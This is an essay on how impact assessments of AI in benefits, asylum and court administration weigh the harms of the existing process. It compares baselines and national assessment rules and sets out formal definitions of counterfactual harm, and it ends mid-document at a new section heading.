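# Counting the harms of the status quo when assessing AI in public administration

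## What is being compared, and why the baseline matters

An impact assessment is a documented review, usually before deployment, of how a system may affect people. Public bodies write them before using artificial intelligence on asylum claims, benefit claims or court cases. Most of these assessments list what the AI could do wrong, such as misreading a file, treating one group worse than another, or leaving an applicant without reasons. But applicants already face a process with its own delays and errors, and they will keep facing it if the agency rejects the AI. Whether a fault in the AI counts against using it depends on what the agency would do instead.

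Suppose a supplier offers a tool to an agency that decides disability benefit claims. The tool reads each claimant's file and writes a one-page summary for the caseworker. In tests, it misstates a material fact, such as the date of a diagnosis, in 3% of files. A panel at the agency must decide whether 3% is acceptable. Caseworkers currently read the files and make their own notes, and nobody has ever checked those notes against the files.

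The panel cannot judge whether a 3% error rate is acceptable until somebody names the alternative. In 1,000 files, the tool would misstate 30. If caseworkers misstate 50, using the tool means 20 fewer errors overall, and if they misstate 10, it means 20 more. The supplier's test result is the same in both cases. Besides the caseworkers' notes, the panel could compare the tool with hiring more staff or shortening a form that leads to mistakes.

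The status quo is the process as it runs today, including its delays, its errors and any software already in use. The baseline is the situation with which an assessor compares the AI system, and the status quo is one possible baseline. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the AI system. An assessor chooses and records the baseline but can only estimate the counterfactual, because each claimant goes through the process once, either with the AI system or without it.

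Suppose an audit now puts the caseworkers' error rate at 5%. The panel knows that the tool makes fewer errors, but it does not yet know whose files they are in. The 1,000 files might divide like this:

| | Caseworker alone would be right | Caseworker alone would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | 930 | 40 |
| **Tool is wrong** | 20 | 10 |

Lehner and Yeo (2025) sort decisions this way in *When is using AI the rational choice?* and name the two cells where the AI makes a difference. The 40 files that only the AI gets right are counterfactual hits, and the 20 that only the caseworker would have got right are counterfactual misses. The agency therefore has a net gain of 20 correct files, but 20 claimants receive wrong decisions that the caseworker would not have made.

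If the error costs those claimants money, they have suffered counterfactual harm, meaning that they end up worse off than they would have under a stated alternative action. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) explains that the natural comparison is often a specific default action, which need not be inaction. The default might be a placebo for a medicine, or standard clinical practice for negligent treatment. The tool does the claimants in the last cell no counterfactual harm compared with today's caseworkers, since their ten files would have been wrong anyway. But it would harm every one of them compared with a reform in which a second caseworker checked every file and caught all ten errors.

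### How a claim moves through an agency

A misstatement in a case file doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, because the caseworker may notice it or the fact may turn out not to matter. Its effect depends on where in the process it occurs.

A claim begins with an application, which the agency registers and places in a queue. The agency then gathers evidence, such as medical reports, payslips or identity papers. In many systems an official interviews the applicant, and in British asylum cases the transcript can be 50 pages or longer. An official applies the law and the agency's policy to the facts and writes a decision. An applicant who loses can usually appeal, first to the agency itself in some systems and then to a tribunal or court. Court cases follow much the same path from filing to appeal, though the steps have different names.

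People wait between the steps of a claim. The backlog is the number of cases the agency has received but not yet decided, and it grows in any month when the agency receives more claims than it decides. It excludes people waiting for a tribunal after a refusal, so an agency can shrink its backlog by refusing claims hastily, which lengthens the tribunal's queue.

An agency can wrongly refuse someone something the law entitles them to, or grant them something it doesn't. Someone wrongly refused has a reason to appeal, but someone who benefits from a wrong grant does not, so the two kinds of error are discovered in different ways, if at all.

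### Where AI enters

Agencies can use software at any of these stages. At the application stage, a triage system sorts claims by urgency, complexity or likely outcome, and a fraud model flags some for investigation. Later, a language model may summarise the evidence or the interview, search the agency's policy documents, or draft the decision letter. In fully automated cases, software grants or refuses the claim without an official looking at it.

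The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two of these uses in British asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries, and caseworkers use it before the interview and when they write the decision. Both tools were in use by April 2026, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). In a second answer that month, Norris described the summary tool as an aid and said caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim.

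That is true of the design, but it does not settle how much the tools influence decisions. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that both tools generate new text rather than just retrieving existing text, so they can shape a case without deciding it. If a caseworker relies on a summary instead of rereading 50 pages, a detail missing from the summary may play no part in the decision. The Home Office guards against this for policy search by requiring caseworkers to open the full country note before they rely on it, but a busy caseworker has less reason to go back to a transcript she has already read.

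How officials work with a tool matters as much as the task it performs. Lehner and Yeo distinguish several patterns of use. An official may accept every output, or accept only those in which the system is confident and decide the rest herself. She may also read the recommendation and its explanation before deciding, or decide first and consult the system only when she is unsure. The same software can lead to different errors under each pattern, because each combines its output with her judgment differently. An assessment therefore has to define "the AI system" as the tool together with the way staff will use it, and define the process it is compared with in the same way.

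### Absolute and comparative standards

An absolute standard sets a level of safety that a system must reach whatever the alternative is, for example, at most 2% of files misstated, or written reasons for every refusal. Under a comparative standard, the test is whether the system is safer than what would otherwise happen.

A tool can fail a fixed error ceiling even though it is more accurate than the caseworkers it would replace, or pass even though it is less accurate. Suppose a benefits agency sets a ceiling of 2% and its caseworkers misstate 5% of files. A tool that misstates 3% fails, and the agency keeps its caseworkers. If another agency sets the ceiling at 4% and its caseworkers misstate only 1%, the same tool passes and triples the number of errors.

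Proposals for assessing public-sector algorithms have long contained both standards, often without separating them. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) wanted communities to be able to judge where, or if, the use of a system is "acceptable", which is an absolute question. They also wanted each agency to explain why its system would have a net positive impact on the people affected, which requires a baseline because a net impact is a change from something. AlgorithmWatch's assessment tool, *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* (revised December 2025), treats trust in public authorities as the ultimate benchmark. An assessor could apply that test without learning anything about the process the system would replace.

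Reisman and colleagues took environmental impact statements as one of their models, and in environmental law the comparison is explicit. The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), as later amended, requires a description of the current state of the environment (the "baseline scenario") and an outline of how that state would probably evolve without the project. The equivalent US provision, in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, called for "alternatives to the proposed action". Since Congress amended it in 2023, it has also required an analysis of any negative environmental impacts of not going ahead. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* has a similar rule for appraising public spending. Officials must always keep "business as usual", the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue, on the shortlist as the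 benchmark for the other options.

Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that impact assessments "fundamentally rely on counterfactual reasoning", but they also give good reason to distrust it. The "impacts" in an assessment are proxies for harms, chosen partly because an institution can measure them, and they may differ from what people actually suffer. When an assessor weighs harms against benefits, small gains for many people can excuse severe harm to a few. Watkins and colleagues cite unhealthy development projects next to minority communities, where assessors accepted the local harm because the benefits were widespread.

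A second weakness is that a comparison can set a very low standard. An agency that has cut its staff for ten years will have a poor process, and almost any tool will look good beside it.

These objections are reasons not to let the comparison decide everything, but an assessment still needs one. A panel that rejects the tool because 3% is too many is also making a choice that affects claimants. If caseworkers misstate 5%, more claimants will have errors in their files. Absolute limits can protect people from treatment that no average gain would justify, but the panel can't use them to work out whether claimants are better off with the tool or without it.

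### Why the two sides are unequally visible

When the tool omits a line from a medical report and a claimant loses her benefit, the error has an identifiable source and date. An agency that keeps logs can check which version of the software ran and when. A lawyer can compare the summary with the report, and a newspaper can print both. Now suppose the same agency takes five months to decide claims that it could decide in four with a few more caseworkers. Ten thousand claimants each wait an extra month. Some borrow and some fall behind on rent, but no official has made an identifiable mistake, and the delay seems normal because the agency's monthly figures look like last year's.

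Lehner and Yeo illustrate this asymmetry with a small model of cancer screening that uses invented numbers. In every 1,000 patients, a clinician who uses AI finds 25 cancers that she would have missed alone, and misses 10 that she would have found. They assume that reviewers trace 80% of the misses to the AI but only 1% of the finds, because a missed cancer sets off an inquiry and a correct diagnosis doesn't. On average, the clinic's records therefore attribute eight misses and 0.25 finds to the AI.

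The model next calculates the clinic's average gain or loss per patient by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability. The AI raises this average from 0.18 to 0.40. The model then adds credit and blame for outcomes in which the AI made the difference, multiplying the probability of each by the chance that someone discovers the AI's role and by the credit or penalty that follows. Lehner and Yeo set the penalty for a traced miss at 30 and the credit for a traced find at 5, which lowers the average to about 0.15, less than the 0.18 without the AI. A self-interested clinic would therefore reject a tool that improves its diagnoses. Other numbers would give other results, and a benefits agency has no exact counterpart to a malpractice suit. But officials who answer for traceable errors, and seldom for untraceable ones, face the same incentive.

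Lehner and Yeo's real example is Cruise, the self-driving taxi company that belonged to General Motors. In September 2023 Cruise reported that its taxis were at fault in 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars in San Francisco. About a week later a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo note that a human driver would not have made the taxi's mistake. In their reading, Cruise's overall safety record hardly affected the decision.

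The harms of old software can be as hard to see as those of old delays. American courts and parole boards use a risk score called COMPAS, which predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Some of its errors have surely led to the release of dangerous people, but few people blame it because nobody can show what a board would have decided without the score. A replacement would be easier to blame, because anyone could calculate what COMPAS would have recommended and publish the cases in which the new score did worse. Under either system, nobody can identify the prisoners who stay in jail on a mistaken prediction and would never have offended again.

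The imbalance does not always favour the status quo. If an AI summary omits a fact and nobody returns to the transcript, the error may be as hard to detect as a caseworker's. The staff who know the present process best are also poor judges of their own mistakes. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overrate their unaided accuracy and, when shown an error by the AI, to feel sure that they would have avoided it. An assessor who relies on complaints, press reports and staff opinion will tend to gather evidence about one side of the comparison and very little about the other.

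She has to look for the missing side of the comparison, and the order of the steps matters. She starts with what the official rules require her to record about the present process, then fixes the baseline before she sees any results, so that she isn't tempted to change it. Next she measures the harm of delay, people's errors and the AI's failures on the same terms, and decides which of these harms she may weigh against each other. She needs to do all this before she can apply the comparison to an actual backlog, test it in live use, and write it into the terms of approval and monitoring.

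## What official assessment rules ask about the present process

Many governments now prescribe a form or a rule for assessing AI. A useful rule would require the agency to describe the status quo and would let that description affect the risk score, the safeguards or the decision to go ahead. Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand all ask agencies about the status quo or about alternatives to AI, but the European Union's AI Act includes no such question. Even the governments that ask rarely define how the answer affects the assessment.

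### Canada

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, whose answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Up to 55 of these points come from questions about data, up to 52 from questions about the impact on people, and up to 22 from questions about the project and its purpose. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the project's impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher.

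Suppose a project has a raw score of 49, which is 29% of 169 and falls in Level II. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 41.65, just under 25%, and the project moves to Level I. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires outside experts or other qualified reviewers to examine projects at Levels II to IV, so this project would no longer need that review. At Levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision.

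The scoring gives no credit for improving on the status quo. Answers to the risk questions can only add points, and the only deduction is for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy protection. An agency adopting the summary tool that misstates a fact in 3% of disability files would get the same score whether its caseworkers currently make such errors in 5% of files or 1%, provided its other answers were the same.

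There is a good reason for this, which is that the score decides how many safeguards a system needs, and a risky system needs safeguards even if it is better than what it replaces. A department that could offset risk points by citing a severe backlog might escape peer review when its staff were under the most pressure to cut corners. But this reasoning holds only if somebody compares the system with the existing process elsewhere, and the score, which leaves that comparison out, is the most visible result of the assessment.

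Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how one published assessment treats information about the status quo. When new information arrives about an employment insurance claim, officials may have to recalculate the benefit. The assessment puts the volume at about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, rising to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department would close the files with no predicted change and have officers review the others first. Officers would check a random sample of the closed files, and would recalculate any claim if the claimant asked about it.

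The form included a question about the consequence of not deploying the system. The department chose "Service cannot be delivered in a timely or efficient manner", an answer describing harm from the status quo, and this added two points to the project's risk score. No other answer about the reasons for automation changed the score, including the department's statements that the system would be very effective and that it had considered non-automated alternatives. The project still finished at Level 1 with a raw score of 30, on an older form whose points cannot be compared with today's maximum of 169.

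The two points may have a sensible explanation, which is that the form treats dependence on software as a risk in itself. An agency that can't deliver a service on time without a piece of software will find that software hard to switch off. An outage would stop payments, and managers who discovered a fault might keep the system running because the backlog would return the next day.

But the question arose from a concern that departments were adopting AI because it was popular. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies proposed it in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, as part of a new set of questions on the reasons for automation. In the 2019–20 fiscal year, about 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI, with more than 300 projects under way, and the form did not require any of them to show that automation was necessary. Bitar and colleagues wanted departments to say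 whether they had considered manual processes and what would happen if they did not deploy the system. They proposed no points for the answers. They dealt with dependence on a system separately, under the rules on keeping a service running when a system fails.

A question that began as a request for justification came to add risk points. This has a small but perverse effect, because a department scoring just below a threshold has a reason to play down the harm its backlog is doing. On the current scale, a project with 42 points is at Level I, while one with 44 is at Level II and needs a peer review.

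The Secretariat has since rewritten the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) kept the question about not deploying, with almost the same answer options, but added several questions that would help an assessor much more. Departments now state their service standards, their current performance against them and the change they expect from the system. They report whether clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees have raised harms in the existing service. If a system will cover only some clients, they also consider whether leaving out the others could harm them.

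The new text does not show the points for each answer, and the Secretariat's scoring guide gives totals only for whole areas, so it is unclear whether the old answer still adds two points. Under the guide, questions about the project can only increase the raw score, so any points the answer carries today still count against the system. The same is true of any points for the new question about harms in the existing service. The scoring could change again, since Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, describes repeated revisions to it and notes that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress.

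The guide also requires a department to choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. A low score can therefore mean either that the risk is low or that the department does not know. This matters most for a department that has never studied its own process.

Better questions alone would not have fixed the employment insurance assessment. The department pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers, including those on why it preferred automation and how automation would affect people's rights. It did not say how long claimants had been waiting, how many of them were owed money or how often officers made mistakes. It also consulted nobody outside the federal government. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which examines impact assessments in fields from the environment to privacy, warns against this reliance on self-assessment.

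The missing figures matter because the model makes mistakes. The department reported that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. It described the worst case as the model marking a file as unchanged when the claimant is entitled to more money, yet elsewhere on the form it answered that there were "No trade-offs". Suppose the 90% means that nine in ten of the files marked "no change" need none. Closing 100,000 of them would then wrongly close 10,000, including some that belong to people the department had underpaid. The model costs these underpaid claimants money if officers would otherwise have reached their files within a year, but not if nobody would ever have opened them, and readers can't tell from the assessment which is true.

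### The United States

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025) requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. This category is presumed to include AI used as a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers or setting bail and parole.

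An agency might argue that a tool that summarises a disability file is not the "principal basis" for the decision, because it only helps the caseworker, who makes their own judgment. The memorandum allows for this argument, although it also warns that AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. If the argument succeeds, the agency does not have to compare the tool with anything.

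For high-impact systems, the agency must state the expected benefit of the AI "as compared to existing agency processes" and document the potential impacts "of using or not using AI". The second requirement covers the harm that would continue if the agency rejected the system. For the disability tool, a good answer would report the caseworkers' 5% error rate next to the tool's 3%, along with the time claimants wait under each process.

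An agency could also comply with a poor answer. It may support its claim of benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so it could write that the tool will speed up decisions without ever checking a caseworker's notes. The memorandum doesn't require a comparison with the best non-AI alternative, such as hiring more caseworkers or simplifying a form, and it gives no rule for weighing the two sides. An independent reviewer inside the agency comments on the assessment before the official who accepts the risk signs it, and the value of the comparison depends largely on these two people.

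Under the waiver rule, a harm of the status quo can justify lifting a safeguard. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a required safeguard after finding in writing that complying with it "would increase risks to safety or rights overall". Suppose a flood destroys thousands of homes and an agency wants to use AI to sort emergency aid claims. If full testing would take two months, families would wait that much longer for money. The officer could decide that the delay is more dangerous than the errors the tests might catch. Under Canada's scoring, a harm of the status quo can only add safeguards, and only if the extra points push a project into a higher level.

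The officer may also waive a safeguard without such a finding if it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. A requirement can impede an agency without harming anyone it serves. To limit abuse, the officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments, so outsiders may learn why an agency dropped a safeguard without seeing how it compared the AI with its existing process.

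Agencies can exempt small, short pilots from these minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. An agency can use such a pilot to measure the AI and the status quo side by side before it writes the full assessment. However, people in the pilot may have less protection than people subject to the finished system. Agencies must let them opt in or out, but only "when possible".

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that writes technical standards, contains a looser version of the same idea. Its MAP 3 section covers understanding a system's expected benefits and costs compared with "appropriate benchmarks", which could be the status quo, a rival product or a fixed target. Elsewhere, the framework says that managing the risks of AI that replaces human work requires some baseline for comparison, but that such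 baselines are hard to standardise because AI systems and people do tasks differently. For example, a caseworker and a summary tool may both misstate 3% of files, but the caseworker may get dates wrong while the tool leaves out whole conditions.

The most detailed questions about the status quo appear in bills that Congress has not passed. Watkins and colleagues note that the first Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in 2019, would have made companies with large user bases assess their automated decision systems. Under the 2022 and 2023 versions, before replacing or enhancing a process for making important decisions about people, a company would also have to describe the existing process, record its known harms, shortcomings and failures, and explain why the company needed the new one.

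A benefits agency that answered those questions would have to find out how often its caseworkers make mistakes before it could praise the tool. But the bills target private companies in areas such as lending, housing and employment. The organisations that decide asylum and benefit claims would have no such duty, even though they often have better records of the old process than any company does.

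### New Zealand and Australia

Of the governments covered here, New Zealand has the clearest instructions. Its *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (data.govt.nz, 2023), prepared by the national statistics office, has a section headed "Status quo comparison". Agencies explain how staff do the work now, how the benefits and risks of current practice compare with those of the algorithm, and what they would lose by not using the algorithm. They also describe other approaches, including ones without AI, that might achieve similar results at lower risk, and explain why they rejected them.

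Two later sections of data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire* also involve the comparison. The section on bias includes a question about other tools or approaches with a lower risk of inaccurate or unfair outcomes, and the section on testing covers the algorithm's performance compared with the status quo. To answer the testing question properly, an agency would need results for both the algorithm and the existing process, so it could not simply assert an improvement in its business case.

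One of the guide's case studies describes an algorithm that New Zealand's welfare agency uses to find school leavers at risk of long-term unemployment, so that it can offer them training and support. Among those rated high risk, the young people who used the service did better in education and spent less time on benefits than those who did not. This is evidence about the training and support, but it does not show what the algorithm added, because the young people might have found the service through a teacher or a job centre. To judge the algorithm, an agency would have to compare it with another way of finding them.

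These instructions have little force because each agency may adopt all or part of the documents as it sees fit. The comparison with the present process also becomes less prominent by the end of the assessment. In the final report template on data.govt.nz, the overall risk profile starts with the number of potential harms in the project, sorted by the risk that remains after safeguards. A decision maker who reads only that page learns nothing about the existing harms the algorithm might end.

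Australia's federal assessment tool separates benefits from risks even more sharply. The agency records the expected benefits of the AI and the non-AI alternatives in one section, and rates the system's inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards, in another. A convincing account of the benefits does not lower that rating, just as it does not lower a Canadian score. This keeps enthusiasm for a project from influencing the risk rating, but the reader has to consider the two sections together. Western Australia's framework comes closer to a direct comparison, because it includes a question about the loss from not proceeding.

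### The European Union

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess the effect of a high-risk AI system on fundamental rights before they first use it. Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT*, explains that the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. The assessment must contain six things:

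- the organisation's processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it intends to use the system
- the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The list does not include a baseline. The first item comes closest, but it covers the process only once the AI is in use. An agency could describe how caseworkers will use the disability summaries, report that 3% contain a material error and explain how claimants can complain. It would then have addressed every item without revealing that its caseworkers misstate 5% of files when they work without the AI. An asylum agency could likewise list the dangers of a faulty summary without mentioning that applicants now wait two years.

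European data protection law partly fills the gap. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must assess whether the use is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The AI Act lets the rights assessment build on this one. An agency judging whether a use of data is necessary will naturally ask whether it could reach its goal less intrusively, including without AI. But it considers those alternatives as ways to protect privacy. The harm done by a slow or inaccurate present process matters only if the agency chooses to present it as the reason for the new system.

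The EU could still add the missing question about the status quo. The Act requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees its application, to write a template questionnaire for these assessments. Article 27 would not prevent that questionnaire, or an agency's own version, from including a description of the present process. The Act originally applied the duty from 2 August 2026, the date Scott gives, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits and asylum to December 2027 at the latest. An agency should therefore take its deadline from the current text of the Act rather than from older guides.

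### The no-action alternative in environmental law

Environmental impact assessment, by contrast, includes a comparison with what would happen without the project. American agencies call this the "no-action alternative" and present it alongside the proposal and other feasible options, so readers can see the consequences of each in the same document.

Doing nothing can still have consequences that an assessor needs to predict. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised American agencies on these assessments, gave the example of an agency refusing permission for a railway to a new facility. If the refusal would lead someone to build a road and send trucks along it, the no-action alternative has to include the road and the trucks. The Council also explained that "no action" means continuing with the current plan when an agency is revising one, and not going ahead with the project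 when somebody proposes a new one.

Both points apply to public administration. An agency that replaces an old risk score with a new model should describe what the old score does now. An agency considering its first summary tool should describe how caseworkers will cope without it as new claims arrive. Neither agency should assume that the option without AI harms nobody.

Comparing a proposal with the status quo arguably matters more for a benefits agency than for a dam. Errors and delays continue if the agency rejects an AI system, whereas a river mostly stays as it was if nobody builds the dam, so the main environmental risk comes from building it. Yet AI assessment forms follow environmental review more closely in requiring agencies to document impacts in advance than in requiring them to compare alternatives.

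Environmental law also shows the limits of that duty. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the national environmental statute requires agencies to study the consequences of a project, but not to choose the least harmful option. An agency may find that the no-action alternative is better for the environment and still approve the project. The duty does, however, create a public record that opponents can use to challenge the agency's reasoning. Few of the AI instruments would give claimants an equivalent record of the process that already affects them.

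| Instrument | What it asks about the status quo or alternatives | Can the answer change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Current performance, known harms in the existing service, non-automated options and the consequence of not deploying | It can't lower the score. On an older form, one answer about delay raised it |
| United States: memorandum M-25-21 | Benefits compared with existing processes, and the impacts of using or not using AI | An official may waive a safeguard that would raise risk overall. There is no set rule for approval |
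| United States: Algorithmic Accountability bills (2022 and 2023) | The process being replaced, with its known harms and failures | They are not law, and would apply to companies |
| United States: NIST framework, MAP 3 | Benefits and costs against "appropriate benchmarks" | The framework is voluntary, and the user chooses the benchmark |
| New Zealand: algorithm impact assessment | Benefits and risks of current practice, what the agency would lose without the algorithm, and lower-risk alternatives | The decision maker may consider it, but the headline risk profile counts only the project's harms |
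| Australia: federal tool and Western Australian framework | Benefits and non-AI alternatives in the federal tool, and the loss from not proceeding in Western Australia | It does not lower the federal rating of inherent risk |
| European Union: AI Act, Article 27 | Nothing specific | An agency may add a comparison, but Article 27 gives it no defined effect |
| United States: environmental law | The consequences of not going ahead, beside those of other feasible options | It informs the decision without dictating it |

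## Choosing the baseline

Most official forms leave the choice of baseline to the agency. The panel considering the disability summary tool could compare it with the current process, or with that process as it will look in a few years if nobody intervenes. The panel could also use the best non-AI alternative, the standard set by law, or a process that makes no mistakes.

### Five candidates

Today's process is the easiest baseline to measure. The panel can have someone check the caseworkers' notes against 1,000 decided files and count the errors. But a tool approved now may take a year to install and then run for five, and the agency will change in that time. If caseworkers are leaving faster than the agency replaces them, today's waiting time understates what claimants will face without the tool. If 200 recruits are about to finish training, the panel may credit the tool with an improvement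 the recruits would have made anyway.

A forecast of the present process deals with this problem. The UK government tells its officials that "business as usual" includes what people and organisations will do without the proposal and how public bodies will spend their existing budgets, and that it does not mean doing nothing.

However, an agency can easily make its proposal look better than it is by exaggerating how bad things will get without it. Some agencies hardly forecast at all. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded the baselines in US regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2010 and gave them an average of 2.4 out of 5. Of the 72 rules, 15 scored one point, which suggested that the agency had asserted a baseline without any evidence.

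Comparing the tool with the best non-AI alternative shows whether the agency needs AI to get the improvement. If a shorter form would prevent most misstatements, the tool's benefit is only what it adds beyond the form. British officials normally have to shortlist about five options, including one that only just meets the objectives, so that ministers have a real choice. The agency has test results for the tool but can only guess at the effect of an alternative that nobody has yet tried, such as the shorter form. Critics can therefore overestimate what a hiring programme would achieve as easily as suppliers can overestimate their software.

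A legal standard, such as a time limit for decisions, does not fall when the service gets worse, and claimants are entitled to it. But the law may set a deadline without setting a standard for the accuracy of a caseworker's notes, and sometimes no available option meets the legal standard. If claimants wait eight months today and would wait five with the tool, both waits exceed a three-month limit, so the panel cannot use the limit to choose between the tool and the current service.

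An error-free ideal has the same weakness in a more extreme form, because every real process falls short of it. Assessors still need some idea of a correct file to count errors. The tool's 30 misstatements and the caseworkers' 50 are both counted against that standard, and the tool still makes 20 fewer. The ideal misleads only when a panel applies it to only the tool or only the caseworkers. This is likely to happen because people often prefer human decision-makers to algorithms that generally perform better, and some prefer them in the abstract, without clear evidence about either (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024, *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*).

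### Harm relative to a default

Philosophers and computer scientists have also had to choose a baseline when defining harm. *Counterfactual harm* measures harm against a default action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a default level of welfare, and counts someone as harmed only if she ends up below it.

The first definition, written for a list of possible outcomes, is:

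h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action the agency took, ā is the default action, x is the claimant's circumstances, y is what happened to her, and U measures how well off she is. Y(ā) is the outcome she would have had under the default, and the sum covers each value y′ that it might have taken. For each of these outcomes, the assessor works out how much better off she would have been, counting zero if she would have been no better off. He then weights each amount by its probability, given what actually happened, and adds them up. Benefit (b) is calculated the same way, with the two U terms swapped.

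The average gain from an action over the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so two treatments can have the same average effect and do very different amounts of harm. The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the first kills nobody, while half of the people the second kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

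The disability tool resembles the second treatment, because it introduces 20 errors while preventing 40. The paper allows a decision-maker to give harm extra weight. An agency that counted each error it introduced as twice as bad as one it prevented would be indifferent between the tool and its caseworkers.

Beckers and colleagues write the action as X = x, the outcome as O = o, its value to the person as u(o) and the default level of welfare as d. The action harms her if it meets two conditions:

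- **H1:** u(o) < d. She ends up below the default level.
- **H2:** For some other action x′ and some outcome o′ with u(o) < u(o′), choosing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′. The choice cost her something better.

They add a third condition, H3, for what they call strict harm: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would actually have produced. An agency has not strictly harmed her if its alternative would have left her even worse off.

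Ruth, an imaginary claimant, is entitled to disability benefit. With the tool, the agency grants her claim after five months. Its present caseworkers would have taken eight months, and a larger team would have taken four. The legal limit is three months. If each month of waiting reduces her welfare by one unit and nothing is uncertain, the first formula reduces to the number of extra months she waits compared with the default.

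| Default | Harm under *Counterfactual harm* | Harm under Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Today's process (eight months) | None, and a benefit of three months | None, because five months is better than the default level |
| More caseworkers (four months) | One month | Yes, because she is below the default level and hiring would have served her better |
| Legal limit (three months) | Two months, if some action would have met the limit | Yes, because hiring would have been quicker, even though it would also have missed the limit |

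Nothing that happened to Ruth differs between the rows.

The second definition also depends on which actions the assessor includes. If he lists only the tool and today's process, no option would have served Ruth better, so H2 fails and she suffers no harm under this definition, even when the default is the legal limit. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver. The manufacturer considers two options, hitting the fence or hitting the stationary car. The driver adds a third, alerting him in time to steer around the stationary car. An agency can likewise avoid a finding of harm by leaving hiring off the list of options.

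Under the first definition, a default action can never harm anybody, because the formula compares it with itself. If the agency makes today's process the default, an eight-month wait cannot count as a harm to Ruth. Once the tool has become standard practice, the agency could make it the default, and then the tool's harms would not count either.

Beckers and colleagues raise a related objection, using the case of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines in prescribing a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. They argue that the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, yet the formula gives zero if the guideline treatment is the default. *Counterfactual harm* discusses a similar case and recommends taking "no treatment" as the default when the question is how dangerous the treatment itself is. That gives the right answer, but only because somebody chose a suitable default. To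 record Ruth's present wait as a harm, an assessor likewise has to name something better to compare it with, such as a larger team.

The definitions can also give different verdicts on the ten files that both the tool and the caseworker would get wrong. If today's caseworkers are the default, the first formula counts no harm in these files, even if the errors cost claimants money. Beckers and colleagues use a test of causation that can hold some facts as they were while changing others. In these files the caseworker relied on the tool's summary, so she did not make her own mistake. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the tool, the file comes out right, so the tool caused the loss. *Counterfactual harm* has a second version of its formula that can give the same verdict by ignoring selected chains of cause and effect. The simple formula suits a panel deciding whether to buy the tool because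 it shows what the purchase would change, but a claimant seeking compensation has good reason to prefer the causal one.

Neither paper gives a general rule for choosing the default, and both treat the freedom to choose it as an advantage. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose AI system is more accurate overall than its doctors but misses a patient's operable tumour. The family compares the result with what a doctor would have found. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. The definitions show exactly where the two sides disagree, but an agency still needs a reason to prefer one default to another.

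### Comparing AI with real officials

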